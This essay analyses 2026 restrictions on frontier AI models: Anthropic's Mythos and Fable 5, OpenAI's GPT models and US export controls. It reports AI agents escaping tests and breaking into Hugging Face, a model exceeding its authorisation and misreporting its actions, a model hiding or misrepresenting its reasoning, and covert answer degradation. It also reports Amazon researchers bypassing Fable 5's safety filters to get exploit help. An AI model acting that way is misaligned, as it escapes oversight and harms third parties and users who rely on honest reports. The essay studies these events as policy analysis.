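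Some evidence supports his view. Willison wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, already on sale, had a strong reputation for finding flaws. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who said that AI-written reports sent to open-source projects had been rubbish until about a month earlier, when they began to describe real flaws. A few of these reports may have come from Anthropic's early tests of Mythos, but probably not all of them did. Even Anthropic accepted that many models on general sale could find large numbers of flaws.

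Mythos Preview's advantage seems to have been greater in building attacks than in finding flaws. The difference between 181 working attacks on Firefox and two is too large to put down to luck. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which had 32 steps. A criminal with a list of flaws still has to turn one into an attack, so the ability to build attacks matters more to the case for restriction than the number of flaws found.

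However, the Firefox experiment compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous model, not with competitors' models. Mozilla's results have the same limitation. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, but in a different version of Firefox, and it may also have searched harder. A better test would give several companies' models the same code and budget, then have experts check the reports without knowing which model wrote each one. Without such a test, both Schneier's flat denial and the common belief that only Mythos could have found these flaws go further than the evidence.

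The advantage did not last long. Happe and colleagues consider OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out later in April, comparable to Mythos Preview. The firms Anthropic had turned away could buy GPT-5.5 instead, so the restriction hurt them less, but it also became less useful. How much less useful depends on OpenAI's safeguards, because an attacker who can get past them does not need Mythos.

OpenAI restricted only the risky uses. In the spring it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for defensive work, and expanded its trusted access programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*. It later gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, to hunt for flaws, study malicious software and analyse past attacks. An accountant with no interest in security work could use the ordinary GPT-5.5 from its release,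 but had to wait nine weeks for a model of the Mythos class. That wait is the hardest part of Anthropic's decision to justify, because nobody feared that accountants would misuse the model.

### Who had to wait

Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A small competitor without access lost a useful tool and some of its ability to compete with companies that had it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Lobbying favours firms with the right contacts. Axios also said that selective access suited the AI companies commercially, since they could charge for powerful models while keeping them from people they did not trust.

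Anthropic had a good reason to start with large organisations. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. If a company can admit only 200 organisations, repairing widely used software will protect more people than repairing a small firm's website. But this reason applies to the makers of that software, not to security companies that want to use Mythos on their customers' behalf. If those companies had agreed not to use the model in competing products until others could buy it, they would have had less of an advantage over competitors, but fewer of their customers would have been protected.

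The complaint that Anthropic was picking winners is partly about who made the choice. Hayek wanted general rules that everyone could know in advance, and in April Anthropic had published no test that a firm could pass to gain access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work, but it was still running the programme itself eight months later. The verification programme it expanded in October is closer to a general rule, since any security team can apply.

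All 11 launch partners had their headquarters in the United States, although attackers can strike a hospital in any country. The June expansion helped, because it admitted NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic was not entirely free to go faster because, as Happe and colleagues note, the US government opposed giving Mythos to more companies. They also worry that European and poorer countries will depend on a few American and Chinese developers for tools they need to defend themselves.

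Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply for Mythos Preview from the start, through a separate Anthropic programme. In August Anthropic announced a further $35 million for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). These measures address the complaint that Anthropic had left volunteers out, but they do not solve the volunteers' main problem, which is lack of time. All of the $35 million is in credits for Anthropic's models. Credits can help a project draft repairs, but someone who understands the code still has to check each one after work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used networking tool curl, received five reports produced by Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real flaw. Finding the flaw was useful, but an expert had to spend time dismissing the other four reports.

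The August announcement also introduced a milder restriction. A business could have Mythos 5 scan its code and suggest repairs, but could not give the model instructions. An attacker cannot easily misuse a service that returns only repairs to the customer's own code, so the supplier does not need to vet each user as carefully. Security companies could also build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. If this had been available in April, it would have let many more defenders benefit from the model at little extra risk, though Anthropic would have had to build it first.

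A service like this is of little use to the three-person firm that tests hospital networks for flaws, because the firm does not own the hospitals' code and needs to attempt real attacks. By May the firm could apply to use Anthropic's weaker Opus models with some safeguards removed, but it could not apply for a Mythos model through the same programme until 6 October, six months after the launch partners got access. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* says that individuals can qualify too. The delay put the firm at a disadvantage but did not shut it out of the trade entirely, since GPT-5.5 was available for most of that time.

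Some critics suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* argued that this was probably at least as important as safety. Some later evidence supports this. When Anthropic released a public version, it included the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and said it would restore that access when it had enough capacity. But a company that is only short of computing power can raise its prices or make customers queue, without vetting them or giving selected ones $100 million of free use. A shortage may explain why the public waited, but not why Anthropic chose the customers it did. This matters to the people who were waiting, because the harm principle does not apply to a shortage, and presenting one as a safety measure would have misled them.

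### Fable 5 and the diverted requests

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. They were the same model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers checked each request. If a request appeared to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead, and the user saw a message explaining the change. Anthropic also limited help with building advanced AI, which caused a separate dispute. Soon afterwards, a US government order interrupted access to both models.

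This restriction was much milder than refusing to sell the model at all. A novelist or a tax adviser could now use almost everything the model offered, and a security tester could use it for other work. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, called it reasonable to reserve the full model for a limited group while security teams were still preparing.

The biology filter rested on weaker evidence than the one for hacking. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic believed Mythos 5 could not replace human experts in developing chemical or biological weapons, but found it hard to say whether the model would enable someone with an undergraduate's knowledge to develop them. Brooks, who wants reasonably certain evidence before any restriction, would probably object. But diverting some questions to another model is a minor inconvenience for most users, and a biological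 attack could kill a great many people, so it is reasonable to accept weaker evidence for the filter than for a ban.

The timing of Fable 5's release is harder to explain. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It released the model a week later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had also just filed confidentially to sell its shares to the public. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company had become more confident in its safeguards.

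There may be an innocent explanation. In its 2 June post, Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to be strong, but Anthropic accepted that they would also block a lot of harmless work. If imprecise safeguards were good enough in June, Anthropic could perhaps have released the model with similar ones in April and spared ordinary users the wait. Anthropic would presumably reply that it needed those two months to build the classifiers and try to break them, but outsiders cannot check this.

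Anthropic said that at least 95 per cent of early Fable 5 sessions ran without diversion. It did not say how many of the other sessions were harmless, but probably nearly all were. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sessions include a diversion, and that only one of the 1,000 involves a user planning something dangerous. Then at least 49 of the 50 diverted sessions belong to people who have done nothing wrong. A low rate of diversion therefore does not show that the filter is accurate, though the diversions may still be acceptable if the remaining session would have caused a disaster.

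The diversions also affected some users more than others. An advertising copywriter might never encounter one, while a biology teacher might encounter several a day. Gizmodo reported that users were refused help with questions that could have come from a third-grader's homework. They still paid for the tokens, although they didn't get the model they had chosen, and Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received, twice as much as Opus 4.8. So people whose harmless requests were diverted bore part of the burden of protecting everyone else. Nozick's argument for compensation applies here. Anthropic could have charged nothing for diverted requests that turned out to be harmless, which would also have given it a financial reason to make the filter more precise.

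Safeguards can also block defenders when they most need help. Happe and colleagues give the example of Hugging Face, which an OpenAI agent broke into after escaping from a test. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use Claude Opus to investigate the break-in, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. An identity check would have solved the problem only if Hugging Face had passed it before the attack.

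### Models held back in the autumn

By autumn, releasing a model to defenders first had become common practice. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cheaper model for finding and repairing flaws, available only to governments and trusted partners. On 30 September, Google announced its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, and gave it first to vetted security experts. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that Google would use their feedback to improve its safeguards but had set no date for a wider release.

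Google released Argon to paying customers on 13 October, after a 13-day wait, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Vetted defenders kept a version without the safeguards against hacking. Such a short delay did small firms little harm, but it cannot have helped defenders much, because Anthropic had found that repairing one serious open-source flaw took two weeks on average. Two weeks may be long enough to correct a faulty filter, which is probably the better justification for Google's delay.

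OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. On 28 September, before the planned October launch, the company said it had shelved the release because of how the model behaved in tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, wrote that the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and did not always report truthfully what it had done. OpenAI had tried to make the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this persistence had to be weighed against the risk of unauthorised actions.

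Checking customers' identities does not help with this danger, because an honest customer's AI agent could do the damage. Mill's objection to protecting adults from themselves has some force if the agent might only delete its owner's files, but much less if it might break into someone else's computer. Another experimental OpenAI model had already got into an Australian health database. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost an improvement rather than a service they relied on. But the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, so it was not obviously a safe alternative.

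OpenAI also restricted itself that month. On 20 September, a research model meant to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The company then paused training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. Limiting sales would not have prevented this incident.

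In November the possibility arose that some models would never go on sale. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it, which makes it much harder to check what they are doing. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, so we can't tell how widespread these views are.

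Keeping such models inside the companies would protect the public from malicious customers, but not from the models themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use would also create the situation Howard warned about in 2023, in which a few companies have the full technology and everyone else gets a limited version. Mills reports the idea of letting outsiders benefit through products for particular fields, such as science or business. Like Anthropic's code scans, these would spread some of the benefits without giving customers direct control of the model. They would do little for Hayek's unknown inventor, whose idea is unlikely to fit a product somebody else designed.

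A company that keeps a powerful model to itself also has to decide what to do with the model's discoveries. If an unreleased model found a weakness in the encryption that banks use, the developer could warn the banks and keep the details secret. This would be easier to justify than most restrictions on a product, because very few people could use such details for anything except attacking or replacing systems. But independent experts could not check how serious the weakness was, and a bank deciding which system to replace first would have to guess.

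The developer could go further and stop looking for weaknesses. That would make sense if nobody else was likely to find them, but if others were close to finding them, stopping would mainly delay defenders. Anthropic had argued much the same in April, when it let defenders use Mythos because it expected others to have similar models soon.

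## Fable 5's limits on building rival AI, June 2026

Fable 5's safeguards against hacking and biological weapons gained Anthropic little and drew complaints from paying customers. The company also limited the model's help with building advanced AI. It again cited safety, but this limit also hindered anyone trying to compete with Anthropic. That makes the company's motives difficult to judge, so the details of the limit matter more than usual.

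### What Anthropic restricted

Anthropic's launch post of 9 June described the visible filters for hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, but did not mention AI research. Anthropic disclosed the limit on AI research on page 13 of its *System Card* (2026), a 319-page technical document.

The limit applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. Anthropic's examples were the systems that run a model's first and largest round of training, the software that spreads training over many computers, and the design of AI chips. A startup fine-tuning a small model to read medical scans should not have noticed the limit, but one training a large general-purpose model from scratch might have. In its original text, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 3 requests in 10,000, from fewer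 than one organisation in 1,000.

In the first version, Fable 5 answered these requests, but Anthropic made the answers worse. It could change the text the model received, steer the model's internal calculations, or add a small set of extra weights, as LoRA does. According to the passage reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, these measures would "not be visible to the user".

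Suppose a four-person startup asks Fable 5 why its training run keeps failing on 500 chips. If Fable 5 openly refuses, the startup loses a few minutes and asks another model. If Fable 5 gives plausible but deliberately weak advice, the startup pays for the answer, may spend a week following it, and may wrongly blame its own design.

### The reaction and the reversal

Researchers began to complain within hours. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, called weakening answers without telling the user "shockingly hostile". He also called the policy "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Ball thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopoly. If he was right, the secrecy also damaged safety, because people who stop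 believing a company's warnings may ignore a true one.

Anthropic had published the policy, but users could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Although Anthropic expected to weaken very few answers, anyone who got poor advice about training a model now had reason to wonder whether the policy was the cause.

The secrecy could also have undermined research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* mentions critics who feared that academics could not test the model properly. A low score on a test of AI research might have meant either that Fable 5 was bad at the work or that Anthropic had weakened its answers on the test. Outsiders need such tests to learn how much AI is speeding up AI research, the danger Anthropic said it was worried about.

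Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to block requests openly, but asked why AI research did not get the same visible filter as hacking and biology. Anthropic hid the safeguard only in AI research, the area where its commercial interest was strongest. It may have done so because a visible block tells a determined user which requests to reword, but the same is true for someone planning a cyberattack, and Anthropic did tell those users when it had blocked them.

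Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." When the new version of the limit applies, people using Anthropic's apps get an answer from Opus 4.8 and a message naming that model. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 normally get a refusal with a reason, but can choose to have an Opus model answer instead.

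### Refusal, deception and competition

Critics often complained all at once that Anthropic refused to help them, deceived them about this, and competed with them. The change dealt with the deception. The startup with the failing training run would now know that it had not received Fable 5's best answer, and could look elsewhere. Lambert praised the quick correction but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Customers cannot easily check for hidden weakening, so they have to take the company's word that it has stopped.

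Anthropic still refused to let Fable 5 help build rival AI. For most customers this was a modest loss, because they could use Opus 4.8, which had been the company's best public model until that week, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease also involves building AI. How serious that problem is depends on how well the filter distinguishes a hospital's research model from a competitor to Claude. Anthropic admitted that it had made the filter's precision a lower priority so that it could launch sooner.

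Visible refusals did not address the complaint that Anthropic was refusing its own competitors. Telling a new laboratory that its request has been refused does not help it catch up with Anthropic. Someone who values non-domination would object that no company should have this power over its rivals, even if it uses that power openly.

### The safety reason

Anthropic worried that its model would speed up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was.

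The strongest form of the argument is that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can learn to check the results. Suppose a laboratory produces a new model every eight months and outside experts need six months to examine one properly, so they finish two months before the next arrives. If AI doubles the speed of research, a new model appears every four months, and the experts are still examining one when the next arrives. Each new model may also speed up work on the one after it. Unless AI speeds up the checking just as much, the laboratory must either wait or use models that nobody has properly examined.

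People who never bought the model would also be in danger, so the harm principle could justify a restriction. Checking customers' identities would not be enough, because a well-known laboratory with good intentions could create the same danger.

Anthropic also considered whether its model might sabotage research at another laboratory, where Anthropic could not monitor it closely. The company thought Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, was unlikely to try. It still counted the limit as a moderate protection because other leading developers would have less reason to use Fable 5 for important research.

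In June, the evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous in this way was fairly weak. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and that AI had fallen well short of doubling the pace of its progress. METR, which tested the model before release, thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

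By November the danger looked much more serious. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress had been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. An early limit is therefore easier to defend than it seemed in June, because a developer cannot take back help its model has already given a rival.

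The limit may have done little to slow the most advanced developers, because OpenAI and Google have powerful models of their own to use in their research. It mattered more to laboratories further behind, which may include careless ones but also include careful newcomers.

### Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, who had opposed SB 1047, thought Fable 5's restrictions on hacking and biological weapons seemed well justified. But in his newsletter that June, he wrote that the safety argument for limiting AI research was unconvincing and that Anthropic had used safety arguments to hinder potential competitors. He pointed out that Anthropic had benefited from other people's open research, including the paper in which his former team at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to use its tools to write competing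 software.

The Microsoft comparison shows why customers may need protection from a supplier. But Anthropic thinks a competing AI model might endanger people who never use it, which a competing word processor does not. Ng's point about open research explains what society could lose if newcomers fall behind, but it does not show that Anthropic owes newcomers its best tool. Under the limit, they could still read and build on all published research.

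Ng also noted that developers had begun to wonder whether it was safe to build on any one company's model. For a small firm, this uncertainty may matter more than the limit itself, because a firm that is not training a large model today may want to in two years and cannot know what its supplier will forbid by then.

### Contract terms and the Windsurf case

Long before Fable 5, Anthropic tried to stop customers from building competitors. Its consumer terms forbid using Claude to develop competing products, as Kotlikov (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5 silently degrades its own performance on frontier AI work*.

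A customer can read a contract before paying, and if Anthropic suspects a breach, its staff can ask what the customer was doing before they close the account. A filter acts at once, without giving the customer a chance to explain, but it leaves the account open for other work. Anthropic argued that it needed a filter because the people most willing to break the terms were the ones it most wanted to stop. That is sensible, since a contract does little to restrain someone who intends to break it.

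A ban on competing products covers much more than dangerous research. It could apply to a recipe chatbot that threatens nobody's safety, if Anthropic considered it a competitor. The June limit was narrower, which fits the safety reason better. But Anthropic called the first version "competitive use safeguards" in its System Card. The label does not prove a commercial motive, but it is an odd choice if competition had nothing to do with the limit.

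In an earlier case, Anthropic gave a reason other than safety. In June 2025 it cut back direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a company that sold an AI coding assistant, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article that ChatGPT wrote, says Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan publicly named the possible sale as a major reason. Windsurf's users risked getting a worse product even though OpenAI had not bought the company.

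Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI had broken the ban on building competing products by using Claude's coding tools before launching GPT-5. OpenAI replied that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's service.

OpenAI could easily manage without Claude, but Windsurf's business was selling a coding assistant, and some of its customers wanted Claude in it. Anthropic could not have defended its treatment of Windsurf under the harm principle, which does not cover losing to a competitor. It could only claim a seller's ordinary right to choose its customers. Kaplan's openness at least let people judge the decision as a commercial one. The case shows that Anthropic was willing to restrict access for commercial reasons. That does not make its safety reason in 2026 false, but outsiders need more than the company's word for it.

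### Evidence that a limit serves safety

The most useful evidence concerns whether the limit also binds Anthropic, which imposed it. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. He thought this would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic's account supports his claim that it used the model for its own research. It wrote that its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively in their research and engineering before release, and it drew its examples of the model's mistakes from 886 of these uses.

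Anthropic could reply that it has better safeguards than its rivals and that a longer lead gives it time to test its models. This would be convincing if it used the lead for testing, and it did later delay training its next model by six weeks. But the best support for the limit is the doubled pace of progress that METR measured, and that acceleration happened at Anthropic, which imposed the limit.

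If weak safeguards elsewhere are the problem, a developer with strong ones should also be able to qualify for full access. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists verification programmes for security teams and life scientists but none for AI developers. Letting an independent auditor decide which laboratories qualify would be less restrictive than refusing them all, and it would make the safety reason easier to believe. It would also help Anthropic's competitors, so the company's willingness to try it would be some evidence that safety is its reason for the limits.

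Anthropic still limited help with AI research when it released Fable 5.2 in November, but it used different methods. Hetzscholdt's article reports that Anthropic held back the model's progress during training in a few areas, such as improving the software that runs on AI chips and designing language models. Anthropic estimated that the model performed at about the level of Opus 5.5 in these areas. Anthropic also passes a narrow set of requests to the older Opus 5 and tells the user when it does. It said it had not restricted traditional machine learning or interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

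Users get no message when the training weakens an answer. But this is less deceptive than the first version of Fable 5, because the weakness is a fixed feature of the model that anyone can measure. According to the same article, METR found that the model often refused a handful of AI research tasks but found no meaningful sign that it deliberately did them badly. METR acknowledged that its methods could miss subtler behaviour.

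Anthropic could still make the limit easier to find. On the product page, the company recommends Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research and describes the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but does not mention the limit on AI research. A startup choosing a model could easily miss the limit, as it could have when reading the launch post in June.

The training limit also applies to vetted customers, since Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model. It is less clear whether the limit applies to Anthropic's own researchers. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. This shows that a stronger version existed, but not that staff kept using it. Anthropic could settle the question by letting an outside evaluator report which versions its researchers use. The waiting period that Amodei proposed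 in November would slow Anthropic's own research as well as its competitors'.

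## The US government decides who may use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, 2026

Anthropic made Fable 5's limit on AI research visible on 10 June 2026. Two days later, it had to close Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all its customers because the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved.

The ban came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that seemed to rule out such a ban. In the order, Trump told officials to design secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers who joined it would give the government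 access to such a model for up to 30 days before any outside partner got it, and would work with officials to choose the first partners. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | None yet |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anyone can buy Fable 5, and vetted partners can use Mythos 5 |
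| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models | Anthropic closes them to everyone |
| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 to return in part | More than 100 US organisations regain access |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6, with limits the government asked for | About 20 companies can use it |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models | Anthropic reopens them the next day |
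| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally | Anyone can use it |

### How a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government (*Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, 2026).

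Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's card or internet address roughly indicates their location, but not their nationality. Many customers are also companies whose software sends the model questions from their own users, and those companies may not know their users' nationality either. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) notes that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose. It gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington, but nobody could have built a nationality check in 90 minutes.

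The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States because of a rule about "deemed exports". The rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the US as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign. Under Lutnick's order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let Fable 5 check a spreadsheet for a Canadian engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa, but not for an American colleague.

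This rule makes sense for blueprints, because an engineer who has studied one can take the knowledge home. It is harder to apply to a model that people use over the internet. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the order legally plausible but thought its legality depended on what Anthropic was exporting. The weights stay on Anthropic's computers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees, not customers. A control on dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, would justify a ban on all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. It was far from clear that using a model counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

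Harvard Law Review was more doubtful. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy a model's abilities through distillation. But a skilled programmer can also work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner as a deemed export. No court settled the question, because Legion LegalTech, which had sued, dropped its case once access returned.

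Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters are private, and Anthropic's customers could read this one only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

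### The disputed bypass

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users could do with the models.

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also showed how to exploit the flaw. As Rozenshtein recounts, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

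Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other models on sale could find them without any bypass. It later reported tests in which several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of the flaws, and Anthropic reported that every model it tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If Lutnick's aim was to keep this ability from China's military, it matters that a Chinese model already had it.

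Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but they are still good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report. They are weaker evidence about what else the same method, or a better one, might have unlocked. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with extra filters, and Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 was better at attacking software than all but the most skilled people. An official who learned that one filter had failed could reasonably worry about the others. Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a method that defeated the safeguards across many kinds of hacking, but admitted that someone probably would eventually.

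More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", as IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* reports. This was especially true of Mythos 5, which only vetted defenders had been using. Outsiders can check Anthropic's argument but not the government's, because the government has not published its evidence.

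Some people suspected that the ban was revenge. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Others thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company which keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make revenge a less convincing explanation, since OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon.

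### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Approving organisations instead of individuals dealt with the nationality problem. Fable 5, the weaker product with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone for another five days. This order makes sense if officials trusted the chosen organisations more than the safeguards.

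Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the method described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the product customers got back was slightly less useful.

The government kept the power to restrict access to the models again. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with officials on protocols for future models. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Customers who build on Fable 5 now depend on both Anthropic's and Lutnick's decisions.

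The new filter suggests that the government could have taken a milder measure, giving Anthropic a week to fix the problem, having the Commerce Department's testers check the result, and closing the model only if the fix failed. Sacks would say that Anthropic had turned down such an offer. But a person close to the company told Reuters that officials contacted it on the same Friday they sent the letter, so it had less than a day to consider any offer. The same person said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release, while an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. Without a public record of who asked for what, we can't tell whether the government tried the milder measure first.

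### What customers lost

Users of Fable 5 went without it for 19 days. Gizmodo calculated in *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* that the model had been on sale for little more than three days. Users could still turn to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so most of them lost an improvement rather than a tool they had long relied on.

The best-known complaint came from Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers. It sued the government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) summarises the complaint, in which Legion said Fable 5 was integral to building and running its platform. The claim is hard to accept in full, because a firm that has had a new model for three days may have started rebuilding its product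 around it but almost certainly still knows how to work with the old one.

Legion's later complaint about uncertainty is more convincing. In a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, its founder, Arthur Rothrock, said the company had no warning of the shutdown and never learned the criteria behind it. Legion has to keep choosing which models to build on, and cannot easily undo the engineering work. Suppose adapting its product to a new model costs $60,000, all of which another shutdown would waste. If the chance of a shutdown is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $6,000, which the firm might accept, but at 50 per cent the expected loss rises to $30,000, and it may be better to wait. Legion cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth. It could reduce the risk by building on an open-weight model.

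Foreign users had a further grievance, because the government treated them as a risk solely because of their nationality. Lutnick said he feared the intelligence services of a few countries, but the ban also covered users such as a dentist in Lisbon or a school in Nairobi. An American criminal could legally have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to tell its American and foreign customers apart. Dean Ball, who had criticised Fable 5's hidden limits, pointed out that the administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping Britain from using America's best models.

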